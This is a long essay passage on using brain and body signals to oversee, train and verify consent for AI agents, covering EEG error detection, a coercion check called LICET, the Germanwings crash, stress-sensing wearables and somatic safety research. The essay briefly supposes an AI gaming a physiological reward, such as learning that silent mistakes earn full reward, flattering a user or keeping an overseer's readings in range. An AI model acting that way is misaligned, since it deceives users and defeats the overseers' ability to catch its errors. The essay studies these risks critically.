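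Giving a human brain signal more weight does not always improve a robot's performance. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a robot succeeded in 22 percent of attempts without the signal, 37 percent when the signal had a weight of 0.3, and 14 percent at a weight of 0.5. The results varied so much between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.45, that the best weight is uncertain.

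Partly because EEG signals are brief and easily contaminated, *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) explores functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which uses light to track blood flow in the brain. Blood flow takes several seconds to respond, so this method may suit training an AI better than stopping a moving drill.

### Errors that nobody notices

In both Baxter experiments, a light showed participants the right answer a moment before the robot moved, so they only had to watch where the arm went. Someone overseeing a coding agent or a payment agent has to work out the right answer themselves, which is most of the job.

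The programmers' 43 failures give a rough idea of how much an error detector could have helped. In 34 of them, participants never produced evidence that could expose the defect. They might have read past the faulty line, but nothing in their tests contradicted what they expected, so their brains had little to react to. In four more, participants recognised the defect but failed to fix it. In the remaining five, they had evidence of the defect but did not recognise it. If the brain can register an error unconsciously, a sensor could reveal what the participant missed in these five cases. Even a perfect detector that led to a fix in all five would have raised the success rate only from 28 of 71 (39 percent) to 33 of 71 (46 percent).

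The treasurer's duplicate payment is like the 34. It looks normal to her, so a cap full of electrodes would record a normal response.

This is also a problem for training. Suppose the software puts the probability of an error response at 0.1 when an agent does good work, 0.1 when it makes a silent mistake and 0.8 when it makes an obvious one. If the reward is one minus that probability, the rewards are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Training would teach the agent to avoid only the obvious mistakes, because silent ones earn the same reward as good work.

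The reaction also depends on what the person expects. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments in which the positive part of the brain's response to a mistake was smaller when the automated agent that made it was less trusted or less reliable. If this holds for AI agents in general, the signal would weaken as the overseer learned that her agent was unreliable, which is when she would most need it. A very reliable agent's mistakes would surprise her more, but she is less likely to be watching when they happen.

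Their own experiment had 30 people listen to songs after a music recommendation system predicted whether they would like each one. The three systems used were right 80, 50 and 20 percent of the time. Alpha waves during the song varied with prediction error, which is the difference between how much the listener enjoyed the song and how much they were expected to, according to a model of their learning. A song that is better than predicted also produces a prediction error, although nothing has gone wrong. Error-related potentials are a different signal, but they may also reflect surprise rather than a mistake, because a robot that takes an unfamiliar route to avoid a child may startle its overseer as much as one that takes a wrong turn.

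### Should a reaction count as a veto?

Sometimes a person will react against an action that she would approve after a moment's thought. A designer then has to choose whether the reaction should block the action permanently or only pause it until the person has decided.

Error rates are one reason to prefer a pause to a veto. Suppose a detector catches 70 percent of errors and wrongly flags 30 percent of correct actions, which is probably a little better than the classifiers in the robot experiments. If the agent is wrong 1 percent of the time, then in 1,000 actions the detector catches 7 of the 10 errors and flags 297 correct actions. A veto would block all 297, whereas a pause would interrupt the overseer 304 times, taking about 42 minutes at 8.2 seconds each. She might then develop approval fatigue and start dismissing the pauses without looking.

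Even if a detector were perfect, the brain response it detected would not be an exercise of the person's authority, because she does not choose it. An admissions officer might react to an unfamiliar surname on a list of accepted students and, on reflection, be glad that the student got in. If her reaction could veto the admission, a prejudice she rejects would overrule her considered judgment. Such a response may still be good evidence that something deserves a second look.

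A reasonable objection is that people already rely on reflexes in emergencies, and a driver who brakes before she has time to think hasn't lost control of her car. But she can release the brake a second later. A brain signal can work the same way if it stops the drill at once and leaves the operator free to restart it. The operator could also decide in advance that her reactions should stop the drill. The signal's authority then comes from that decision, and she should be able to withdraw it.

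DelPreto and colleagues' design is close to this, since the brain signal stops the robot and a deliberate gesture determines what it does next. It suits a drill because a stationary drill is safe. Where stopping is dangerous, as with a patient's drip, even a brief halt triggered by such a weak signal could do more harm than good, and alerting the nurse would be safer.

Reflection can also lead someone to dismiss a correct reaction. A treasurer might feel uneasy about a payment, fail to work out why, and approve it anyway. If the payment is large, the system could respond to the unease by asking a colleague to review it too, and the colleague could check last week's bank statement.

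Training is harder to fix, because a reward based on brain responses takes effect without anyone reflecting on it. If the officer's reaction to the surname becomes part of the reward, the admissions software may learn to reject similar students, and she may never find out why. A designer could ask her to confirm each reaction before the software learns from it, but this would bring back the button presses that Kim and colleagues set out to avoid.

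## Consent and coercion: whether a signal can show what a person intends

A brain response to a robot's mistake is involuntary, so it cannot count as a decision. In LICET, the server treats a payment as freely intended if the treasurer's body stays close to its resting state for a minute. Whether this is reasonable depends on what an intention is and on how reliably coercion disturbs the body.

### What an intention is

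The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional only under certain descriptions. For example, a treasurer might tap her phone once and so press a green button, pay a builder and pay the same bill twice. She intends the first two but not the third. She can give a reason for paying the builder, such as that he has finished the roof, but if someone asks why she is paying him twice, she will say she didn't know she was. For Anscombe, an action is intentional under a description if a "why?" that asks for the person's reason applies to it.

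In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans. If the treasurer decides on Monday to pay the builder €40,000 on Friday, she will keep the money in the account, turn down other uses for it and not reconsider the decision every morning.

An intention is about something specific, such as paying a particular builder's bill. A pulse reading can't show what that is, because a pulse of 84 could accompany a payment of €40,000, a payment of €400,000 or a football match. LICET cryptographically links the reading to one payment, but that link is not evidence that the treasurer had that payment in mind.

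Intention also differs from arousal, willingness and free consent. Arousal is how activated the body is. Willingness means preferring to approve, given the available alternatives. Free consent requires that a person understands what they are agreeing to and could refuse without being wronged for it. A treasurer who approves a payment with a knife at her throat is highly aroused and, in a thin sense, willing. She also intends the payment, because she can say that she is making it to stay alive. But she does not consent freely, because she could be killed for refusing.

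Pereira wants authorisation to verify "voluntary intent". Bodily signals might help show whether an approval is voluntary, but only what the treasurer says or does can show what she intends.

### From calm to consent

The reasoning behind a pass goes roughly like this:

1. The treasurer's readings are close to her calm baseline.
2. If somebody were coercing her, they would not be.
3. So nobody is coercing her.
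4. A person whom nobody is coercing means what she approves.
5. So she means to make this payment.

The second and fourth steps matter most. A refusal also depends on the assumption that people whose readings are far from their baseline are probably not consenting freely. Four people test these assumptions.

| Person approving | Likely reading | Free consent? | LICET's probable response |
|---|---|---|---|
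| A father, terrified, approving his daughter's operation | Far from baseline | Yes | Refuse |
| A treasurer whom a fraudster has deceived | Close to baseline | No | Pass |
| A pilot who means to crash his aircraft | Unknown, possibly close | Nobody is coercing him | Possibly pass |
| A man whose partner has threatened him for years | Close to baseline | No | Pass |

An AI agent that books a hospital's operating theatres might need a father's approval for emergency surgery. His heart may race because he understands the decision, and no surgeon would reject his consent for that reason. Pereira's examples of agent actions include changing drug doses, wiring money and adjusting a power grid. Such decisions can frighten a person who is not being coerced, yet LICET compares everyone with readings taken at rest.

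The deceived treasurer receives an email from the builder's hacked account with new bank details. She intends to pay the builder and doesn't know that the new account is a thief's. Nobody is coercing her, so the fourth step fails, and she has no reason to feel anything unusual. Passing the check could harm her, because LICET's ledger would record a normal cognitive state and perhaps a low risk of coercion, and her bank might cite this record when she asked for the money back.

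The man in the last row approves a transfer to his partner every month under a threat she no longer needs to repeat. His pulse may be ordinary by now, because reactions to a repeated stimulus usually weaken (habituation). Even if he is still tense, his baseline may already include that tension, because he records the baseline while living with her and must renew it every 30 days. LICET also refuses unusually relaxed readings, so it could pass him while he is under threat and then refuse him on the first day he feels safe.

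### The Germanwings flight

On 24 March 2015, an Airbus A320 with 150 people on board took off from Barcelona for Düsseldorf. According to the *Final Report* (2016) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, the captain left the cockpit half an hour later. Within 30 seconds, the co-pilot changed the altitude selected on the autopilot from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. He kept the door locked and did not answer the buzzer, the knocking or the air traffic controllers. About ten minutes after he changed the setting, the aircraft hit a mountain in the Alps, killing everyone on board. BEA concluded that he had acted deliberately.

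The voice recorder picked up his breathing until seven seconds before the impact. A presence check would have passed him for almost the whole descent. BEA does not say that the breathing was calm, and nobody was measuring his pulse or skin conductance, so we cannot know whether a test like LICET's would have passed him too.

LICET might have missed his intention for several reasons. He may already have made up his mind, since he had also selected 100 feet several times on the outbound flight without affecting its path, which BEA suggests may have been a rehearsal. His symptoms had begun in December, so any baseline less than 30 days old would have been recorded when he was already ill. Toxicologists found two antidepressants and a sleeping drug, none of which is in the three drug groups that LICET tests for. The pilots who flew with him in those months reported no concern about his mental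 state.

His movements were also ordinary. Pilots select a lower altitude on every flight, and the hand movement is the same whether they mean to land or to crash. This descent differed in the altitude he selected. The aircraft was transmitting that altitude to the ground, but controllers' screens in France did not yet display it. Controllers might have understood the danger sooner if they had seen it, though they could have done little more than call him, as they did.

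The clearest warnings before the flight were medical. Two weeks earlier, a doctor had referred him for hospital treatment because of a possible psychosis. Two days after that, the same doctor gave him a 19-day sick note that covered the day of the flight, but the airline never received it. BEA's eleven recommendations deal with matters such as psychiatric evaluation, medical confidentiality and pilots' loss of income when they report an illness.

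Most of the experts BEA consulted thought the limited evidence was consistent with a psychotic depressive episode, and BEA considers it probable that he had partly lost touch with reality. His choice may therefore not have been fully free, but nobody was coercing him, so even a perfect coercion detector would have found nothing. Sterz and colleagues list fitting intentions as a separate condition of effective oversight, and a person can fail to meet it while acting voluntarily.

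### What the body reveals about emotion and deceit

The claim that coercion shows in the body would be strongest if fear had a bodily pattern of its own. In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) used 202 laboratory studies of the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, sweat glands and other organs, to compare two hypotheses. The fingerprint hypothesis is that episodes of fear share a bodily pattern that distinguishes them from anger or joy. The population hypothesis is that the body prepares for whatever the situation demands, so fear that makes someone freeze differs from fear that makes her run, and either may resemble anger.

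Emotions changed the body, and the average effect across emotions was an increase for 59.4 percent of the measures, but the pattern did not clearly separate one emotion from another. In one study, fear and anger raised heart rate by nearly the same amount (effect sizes of 1.62 and 1.64, where 0 means no change), and happiness raised it somewhat less (1.08). In another study, fear left heart rate almost unchanged (−0.05). Differences in how experimenters provoked the emotion, such as with films or imagined scenes, explained little of this variation.

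Siegel and colleagues (2018) conclude that no emotion corresponds one-to-one with a bodily pattern. An earlier meta-analysis by Lench, Flores and Bench claimed support for distinct natural emotions, and *The Hundred-Year Emotion War* (Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2013) is a reply to it. Three of the four people who wrote the reply also worked on the 2018 study, so the two do not come from independent groups. Defenders of distinct bodily patterns also argue that laboratory provocations are too weak, and that a clear pattern might appear in real life. Coercion at gunpoint is certainly a stronger provocation than a film clip shown in a laboratory.

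LICET does not need fear to produce a distinctive pattern of readings, because the distance test checks only whether the readings differ from calm ones. This makes the test less vulnerable to the 2018 findings than a program designed to recognise fear. But a refusal therefore cannot show that the treasurer is afraid, let alone that someone is threatening her. And if fear barely changes some people's readings, some frightened people will pass.

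Adding a camera would not necessarily help. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a senior member of the 2018 team, and other psychologists reviewed the evidence on facial expressions in 2019 and reached a similar conclusion. Angry people often do not scowl, and people also scowl when they are concentrating. (An employer in the EU would face legal limits on inferring emotions at work as well.)

The polygraph has a longer record. It measures breathing, sweating and circulation while an examiner asks questions and looks for stronger reactions to some than to others. In 2003, the US National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident could separate lies from truth better than chance, though far from perfectly. It judged them too inaccurate to screen government employees for spies, who are very rare. LICET's task is probably harder because, unlike a polygraph examiner, it has no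 questions to which it can link the treasurer's reactions.

Brain sensors might one day be better at showing what a person intends, since intentions presumably depend on the brain. Afina (2019), in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, suggests that data from soldiers' brain–machine interfaces may help researchers "understand and predict human intent", but does not present this as an established result. Afina also insists that users must always be able to override the technology. If a headset predicted that an officer wanted to fire and she said that she did not, her word should override the prediction.

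### A key that only a calm person can produce

Engineers tried to use physiological signals to resist coercion long before AI agents. *Fighting Coercion Attacks in Key Generation using Skin Conductance* (Gupta and Gao, 2010) describes a cryptographic key that a person generates by speaking a password while a sensor measures her skin conductance. Software converts the reading into 50 bits, which select entries from a table containing both real pieces of the key and garbage. If she is calm, the bits select the real pieces. Stress changes enough of the bits that they select garbage instead.

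The system is meant to deter robbers, who have no reason to threaten a bank manager if they know that she cannot produce the key when frightened. This requires robbers to know about the system and believe that it works. Gupta and Gao assume that they do, and concede that the design could otherwise endanger the user, since she cannot do what the robber demands.

Two experiments tested the idea on 39 people. In the first, participants looked at pleasant pictures and then watched a horror film, while fake heartbeats sped up on the screen. In the second, they typed sentences after a warning that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer and destroy the data. After three minutes the computer restarted as planned, whatever they had pressed. The researcher left them alone with the error messages, then came in and accused them of carelessness. Many became nervous, and some confessed to pressing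 the key.

Skin conductance separated calm from stress well in the second experiment. At one setting, the system wrongly accepted 3.2 percent of stressed readings and wrongly refused 2.2 percent of calm ones. The horror film gave worse results, apparently because some scenes were not frightening enough. With the voice password included, the false acceptance rate was 6 to 15 percent at many settings and reached 22 percent at others, and the system refused at most 4.5 percent of calm attempts.

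These figures are probably optimistic. Gupta and Gao trained and tested the system on calm readings from the same sitting, so the results do not show how many honest users it would refuse on another day. They expect more refusals when users are happy, sad or angry. The calm readings always came before the stressed ones, so some of the difference between them could come from the passage of time. The tests also took place in a quiet, temperature-controlled office.

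The experiments did not involve coercion. A participant who thought she had broken a computer was upset, but nobody was forcing her to approve anything. The researchers acknowledge that ethics rules limited how far they could go. Their results are fair evidence that sudden stress changes skin conductance, but weak evidence of how it changes when a person is being robbed.

Gupta and Gao also considered an attacker who records the victim's stressed reading and uses other people's data to guess which bits have changed. In the worst case this shortened the effective key by roughly 20 percent, which they call a small reduction. But each lost bit halves the number of keys to try, so going from 50 bits to 40 leaves the attacker with about a thousandth as many (1/1,024).

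One suggested use is cockpit doors, so that hijackers could never force a flight attendant to open one. On the Germanwings flight, the captain needed to get in. The recorder picked up knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened, and then what sounded like violent blows. He was almost certainly not calm, so a door that opened only for a calm person would have kept him out as well.

Another defence relies on implicit learning, in which people pick up a pattern without being aware of it, rather than on the person's emotions. In *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* (Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues, 2012), users learn a secret this way, so they can log in with it but cannot tell a robber what it is. A robber who is present could still make the treasurer log in and approve a payment.

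### How often LICET would be wrong

Pereira reports no error rates, but the recommended distance limit of 2.5 implies one. Suppose that the treasurer's five signals follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in five dimensions) when she is calm, and that LICET has measured her baseline perfectly. If the signals are independent, each of the five squared scores in D² averages 1, so D² averages 5 and D is typically about 2.2. The limit of 2.5 is therefore only slightly above her typical distance when calm.

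In statistical terms, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom. This is true even if the signals vary together, because the formula corrects for that. The share of calm, honest sessions that LICET refuses is then

P(D > 2.5) = P(χ²₅ > 6.25) ≈ 0.28

If a user approves five payments a day, each with a 72% chance of passing, and her readings vary independently between payments, all five will pass on only about one day in five (0.72⁵ ≈ 0.19).

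The limit of 2.5 would suit a single signal, which is probably why it looks strict but reasonable. Each extra signal adds another chance to be unusual:

| Signals in the distance test | Calm sessions refused |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 4 | 18% |
| 5 | 28% |

Pereira recommends the same limit whatever the hardware, so a treasurer with a better watch would face more false refusals.

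A short baseline makes LICET refuse more calm sessions. The minimum of five sessions is too few to calculate D. With a few more, D can be calculated, but the estimates are poor and a new calm reading often looks unusual. Under the same assumptions, LICET would refuse about 92 percent of calm sessions after six baseline sessions, 69 percent after ten and 41 percent after 30. Since the baseline expires after 30 days, collecting 30 sessions would mean recording one every day.

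An implementer could raise the limit to about 3.9, which would refuse only 1 percent of calm sessions, given a perfect baseline, but would also let more frightened people through. If fear moves each of five independent signals by 1.5 standard deviations, a limit of 2.5 would catch about 95 percent of frightened people, and a limit of 3.9 would catch about half.

Even a much better test would produce mostly false alarms, because coercion is presumably rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that one approval in 10,000 is coerced, and that the test catches 90 percent of coerced approvals and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Out of a million approvals, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 coerced ones and wrongly flag 49,995 of the other 999,900. Only about 1 alarm in 560 would be real.

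With a false-alarm rate of 28 percent, about 1 alarm in 3,100 would be real. With Gupta and Gao's best laboratory figures, it would be about 1 in 230. The proportion of approvals that are coerced matters more than any of these improvements. If 1 approval in 100 were coerced, as might happen in a business that gangs regularly target, about one in six or seven alarms from the 5 percent test would be real.

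### When a second check rescues the design

A refusal could prompt a second check, such as a phone call, so a false alarm would delay the request by only a few minutes. LICET currently denies the request outright, but this would be easy to change.

Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the cost of the check. Suppose that a coerced payment loses €40,000 and that the second check always prevents the loss. Under the assumptions that gave 1 real alarm in 560, checking every flagged payment saves money on average if each unnecessary check costs less than

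40,000 × 90 / 49,995 ≈ €72

A €100 delay, as in the earlier example, would not be worth it, but a €5 phone call would. If the false-alarm rate were 28 percent, the most a check could cost and still be worthwhile would fall to about €13. If a check cost less than about 40 cents, the charity would do better to check every payment and ignore the watch.

The second check also has to reach someone the attacker does not control. If the bank rings the treasurer while a robber stands beside her, she will say everything is fine. It is safer to call a colleague in another building or hold the payment until she can visit a branch. Meanwhile, the treasurer's phone should show nothing unusual, because a robber who sees a refusal may blame her. The delay must also be harmless, so this approach does not suit the father at the hospital unless the second check takes seconds.

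Where these conditions hold, the check could instead be triggered by a duress code, a second PIN that appears to work but alerts the bank. Gupta and Gao consider their own system much stronger, because a duress code relies on the victim choosing to send a signal, whereas their design is meant to leave her unable to produce the key at all. But because the treasurer chooses to enter a duress code, it shows what she intends. It would also work for the man whose partner threatens him, even if his pulse stayed calm, provided he dared to use it.

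A second check can correct a wrong refusal but not a wrong pass, because a pass doesn't trigger one. The bank would not phone the deceived treasurer or the man whose partner threatens him, because their readings are normal. The design is therefore defensible only if a pass is not treated as evidence of consent. The bank would have to treat a payment made with normal readings exactly as it would treat one from a customer with no watch, and LICET's ledger would have to record "no unusual reading" instead of a low risk of coercion.

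## Wellbeing: whether an AI should answer to how people feel

Stress readings are poor evidence of coercion, but a designer might still care about them because distress is usually bad for the person who feels it. Three easily confused proposals start from this idea. Suppose a charity runs a night helpline where a counsellor supervises an AI system that answers callers' messages.

- **Protecting the overseer.** The counsellor's watch shows that she has slept badly for two weeks, so the charity gives her fewer night shifts.
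- **Restraining the AI.** A caller's readings are unstable, so the AI stops trying to change his mind. The volatility index in *From Interpretation to Restraint* works this way.
- **Treating distress as evidence of harm.** A caller's pulse jumps while he reads a reply, and software takes the jump as a sign that the reply hurt him.

Protecting the counsellor requires evidence about her health but not about the AI. Restraint requires evidence that people with unstable readings are easier to harm. Treating distress as evidence of harm is the most ambitious proposal because it assumes that the reading shows distress, that the AI caused it, and that it amounts to harm.

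### What wellbeing is

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean whatever is ultimately good for a person, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. Money doesn't qualify because it is good only for what it brings. Derek Parfit divided theories of wellbeing into three families in 1984, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls his division standard while arguing for a broader one. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the life that best fulfils their desires. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Knowledge and friendship are common examples of such goods.

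Suppose a man's AI companion has persuaded him that his dreadful novel is brilliant. He is delighted, so on a hedonistic theory his life is going well for now. But he wanted to write a good novel, not to believe that he had, so his desire is unfulfilled. He also lacks knowledge and achievement, which many objective-list theories count as part of wellbeing. A heart sensor cannot measure the novel's quality, so at most it could track his delight.

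Even that is difficult, because pleasant and unpleasant excitement can produce similar readings. Still, distress usually counts against wellbeing on all three kinds of theory. It is unpleasant, most people want to avoid it, and most objective lists include pleasure or freedom from pain. A reliable distress detector would be useful whichever theory is right, though it would miss many other parts of wellbeing.

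### Smartwatch scores and students' own reports

The largest of the recent tests suggests that an ordinary smartwatch is not such a detector. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) studied 781 students in the Netherlands, 730 of whom had enough data for the stress analysis. The students wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for 85 days. The watch calculates a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes using heart rate, heart-rate variability and activity. Four times a day, the students rated the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7 on their phones. The researchers compared each rating with the watch's average score in the surrounding half hour.

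Felt stress and the watch's score were barely related. When a student felt one standard deviation more stressed than usual, the score was only 0.026 standard deviations higher. Each extra point of felt stress went with about half a point on the watch's 100-point scale, so the score would be about 3 points higher when a student felt "very much" stressed than when they felt "not at all" stressed. By contrast, evening scores were about 23 points higher than morning ones.

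The association also differed between students. If it follows a bell curve with the average and spread that Siepe and colleagues estimated, about 35 percent of students tended to have lower scores when they felt more stressed.

Excitement is hard to tell from worry, and Siepe and colleagues suggest that the body can also be under strain without the person feeling it. They cite a study in which the same model of watch recorded higher stress scores after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. Part of the problem may be Garmin's score itself. Its formula is secret, and more than half of all the scores fell between 0 and 25, with many at exactly 25, the top of the "no stress" range. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) found that heart rate alone was more closely associated with felt stress than Garmin's score was.

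The students' answers to a single question were also a crude measure of stress, and they averaged only 2.4 out of 7, which left little variation for the watch to detect. The study also excluded people with moderate or severe depression, so the association might be different among people who are often very distressed. But the result was similar when the researchers changed the length and timing of the comparison window. One of the researchers said in a Leiden University statement (2025) that the watch's stress data are "clearly not an objective measure of what we perceive as stress".

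The association between how well students thought they had slept and how long the watch recorded them sleeping was 0.26, ten times as strong as the association for stress. This supports protecting the overseer, because the charity could plan the counsellor's shifts from her sleep record without guessing at her feelings.

### Why laboratory results look better

Laboratory studies often report accuracy above 90 percent. A well-known example is WESAD, the dataset that Pereira lists among LICET's references. In *Introducing WESAD, a Multimodal Dataset for Wearable Stress and Affect Detection*, Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues (2018) recorded 15 people, mostly men in their twenties, with chest and wrist sensors while they read magazines, watched funny videos and took a stress test. For the test, they gave a speech about their strengths and weaknesses to three supposed recruitment specialists, then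 counted down from 2,023 in steps of 17, starting again after every mistake. Software told stress from the other conditions with 93 percent accuracy using the chest sensors and 88 percent using the wrist sensors, compared with 70 percent for always answering "not stressed".

An accuracy of 93 percent and an association of 0.026 are on different scales, and they come from very different tasks. The WESAD software had to distinguish a stressful interview from quiet reading, whereas the watch had to follow small changes in mood over three months of daily life, which included coffee, stairs and hot weather. The laboratory participants avoided caffeine for an hour beforehand and hard exercise all day. They also spoke only during the stress test, and Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that the software may partly have learned to recognise speech from breathing.

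In WESAD, the label "stress" meant that the person was taking the stress test, whatever they felt. In questionnaires, participants reported feeling worse during the test, but also more energetic and focused than while reading, and more engaged than distressed. A system that treated these readings as signs of harm would count a demanding job interview as harmful. Mild pleasure was harder to detect than stress. When the software also had to identify amusement, accuracy dropped to 80 percent, mostly because it confused amusement with the neutral condition.

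One system has gone through both kinds of test. *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (Abdel-Ghaffar, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes a stress detector for Google's Fitbit watches. The researchers who developed it all worked for Google, and so did their volunteers. Forty-five people took an online version of the same stress test, and 87 wore the watch for a week of ordinary life.

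They report 85 percent accuracy in daily life, but a program that never detected stress would have been about as accurate, because their other figures imply that people were stressed in only about 15 percent of the minutes tested. The detector caught 47 percent of stressed minutes and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the others, which gives a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy rates for stressed and unstressed minutes) of 69 percent. This is clearly better than chance, but only about six points above the 63 percent obtained by shuffling the detections to random times. Chance was above the usual 50 percent because a detection counted as correct if it came within ten minutes of the reported stress.

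Changing the device can also reduce accuracy. In *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors* (2025), software trained on the study's own data reached an area under the curve of up to 0.953 with one research wristband, where 0.5 is chance. A tool the researchers had trained earlier reached 0.723 with the same wristband. Better data may narrow the gap. *FEEL* (2026), a comparison across many datasets, found that models trained only on laboratory data generalised poorly, while models trained on everyday data also worked well in the laboratory.

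### Teaching a car with a driver's pulse

A body signal can be useful for training an AI even if it is a poor measure of wellbeing. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used one to teach a simulated car to drive through a maze. When people are frightened, the body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, so each pulse in the finger becomes smaller. Four licensed drivers each drove through the maze for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. A neural network then learned to use the view through the windscreen to predict the size of the pulse on a scale of 0 to 1. It predicted small pulses near walls and in tight turns.

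The car then learned by trial and error, with a reward that combined its task and the predicted pulse:

reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse

The task reward was for speed, distance or reaching a goal, with a penalty for crashing. λ set the weight of the task reward, and the rest of the weight went to the predicted pulse. Suppose λ is 0.25 and the task is speed. If the car passes close to a wall with a task reward of 0.8 and a predicted pulse of 0.2, the total is 0.35. If it drives more slowly on a clear stretch, with a task reward of 0.5 and a predicted pulse of 0.9, the total is 0.80. The total reward therefore favours avoiding the wall even before the car has hit one.

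With λ at about 0.25, the car learned faster than with the task reward alone and drove for longer before crashing. When the predicted pulse made up nearly all of the reward, the car stayed safe by hardly moving. McDuff and Kapoor also tried replacing the predicted pulse with a reward for distance from the nearest wall, which worked less well. They think the network had also learned to recognise other dangers, such as turning at speed.

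This is good evidence that people's fear can help a machine avoid crashes, at least in a simulator, but much weaker evidence that distress can reveal whether an AI is harming someone. No person was connected to the car while it learned, and the four drivers had reacted to their own driving, not to anything an AI did. In the maze, the drivers were mostly frightened by things that damaged the car. In a conversation, distress is not so simply connected to harm, since good advice may upset a caller.

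### Somatic AI safety

m3data's *Somatic AI Safety*, by Mathew Mark Mytka, is the project that comes closest to treating distress as evidence of harm ("somatic" means "of the body"). Mytka argues that existing safety work measures the model and neglects what happens between the model and the person. m3data's *The Framework* describes a conversation as a "coupling" of two systems, in which the AI's words change the person's body and the person's replies change what the AI writes next. The hypothesis is that how the text and the body vary together can distinguish a healthy exchange from one in which the person is stressed or is gradually surrendering their judgment to the model. If so, a safety system could intervene during the conversation.

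The main example in m3data's *Preliminary Findings* is a session in which a researcher wore a heart monitor while discussing *Grunch of Giants*, a book by Buckminster Fuller, with an AI model. The model kept denying that the book existed, even after the researcher gave its ISBN and quoted from it. Mytka reports a significant bodily reaction to such denials, and says the reaction began before his measures of the text showed a problem.

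m3data's *Limitations* is frank about how little this establishes. The main participant is the researcher himself, and fewer than ten sessions include body data. Mytka has observed correlations but has not run controlled experiments, and he has no baseline for a normal conversation with an AI. He worries that others could use the tools for surveillance or manipulation, and does not claim to have a complete safety solution or want monitoring to be compulsory. For the same reason, he is withholding the detection methods until a group of stewards is in place to oversee their release. His tool for recording heart data is public, but nobody outside the project can check how it identifies a harmful conversation.

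The evidence may also be partly circular. A development note from m3data describes changes to the text measures in December 2025 that brought them into line with the body signal. Any closer agreement between the two after that is not independent support for either.

The book example also shows why a sensor might add little. The researcher had the book open on his screen, so he already knew the model was wrong and could have reported it. Someone who had never heard of the book might have believed the denial and felt nothing.

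### Three hard cases

An AI can harm people who wear no sensor. For example, a letting agency might use an AI to choose tenants, and the AI might wrongly reject everyone who has moved house twice in a year. The manager's sensor might show that he is pleased with how quickly the AI works, but no sensor would show that the rejected applicants are upset. Giving every applicant a watch would be absurd, and many would not learn of the rejection until long after the AI had made it.

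Other harms feel pleasant or appear only later. The would-be novelist enjoys every conversation with his AI companion, and may feel the damage only when he has left his job and no publisher will take the book. If his heart stays calm during those conversations, a flattering AI could look safe. The project's list of dangers includes gradual loss of independent judgment and attachment to an AI that displaces human relationships, which Mytka hopes to detect by tracking people over many sessions. That would work only if the harm left some trace in the body or the text, and the project has not yet shown that it does.

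A caller's pulse may also jump for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as his baby crying or a climb up the stairs. Or it may jump because the AI has told him something true and useful, such as that his chest pain needs an ambulance. The AI caused that distress, but saying nothing would have harmed him. Training an AI to avoid such reactions would teach it to withhold bad news.

### Distress as a reason to ask

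Distress can still justify an inquiry. Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues used a similar process to label data. Each day, they gave volunteers a list of times when a sensor had recorded a rise in their skin conductance, and the volunteers chose a cause for each: heat or exertion, humidity, stress, or unknown.

On the helpline, a flag could prompt the counsellor to read the conversation. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 conversations harm the caller, all 10 cause distress, and the sensor performs as the Fitbit detector did in daily life. It would flag about 5 of the harmful conversations and 89 of the others. Blocking the AI after every flag would interrupt 89 callers it had not harmed, some in the middle of urgent advice. The counsellor could manage to read all 94 flagged conversations, and can tell a cruel reply from an honest one.

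Comparing many callers would make the flags more informative. If 9 percent of callers are normally flagged after a reply, a standard reply sent to 1,000 callers should produce about 90 flags, give or take 9. If one reply produces 150, crying babies and stairs are unlikely to explain the difference, because they don't depend on which reply a caller receives. The reply may still be distressing because it is true, so somebody has to read it before the charity changes it.

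The absence of a flag should be treated as very weak evidence that a conversation was harmless, since in this example half of the distressing harms and all of the pleasant ones go unflagged. The counsellor would therefore also need to read a random sample of the conversations in which nobody seemed upset.

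## How the signal can be gamed: by the overseer, by outsiders and by the AI

Most of the errors described so far have been accidents, as when the weight of the driver's legs held down the pedal at Waterfall. But once a reading determines what an AI system may do, some people gain by changing the reading. An overseer may want fewer interruptions, and a thief may want a payment to go through. The AI may also do better on its training objective if the reading stays in range.

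### Drivers who learned to satisfy the sensor

Some of the best evidence about overseers comes from partly automated cars, whose drivers must both watch a machine and satisfy a sensor. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied 14 people who had never used such a system. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month in a trial run by the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At the time, Autopilot monitored the driver's attention only through the steering wheel, mainly with a sensor that measured turning force.

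If the sensor registered nothing for a while, the central screen showed a grey icon, a flashing blue light and a message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver still did nothing, the icon turned red and the car sounded tones. Finally, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

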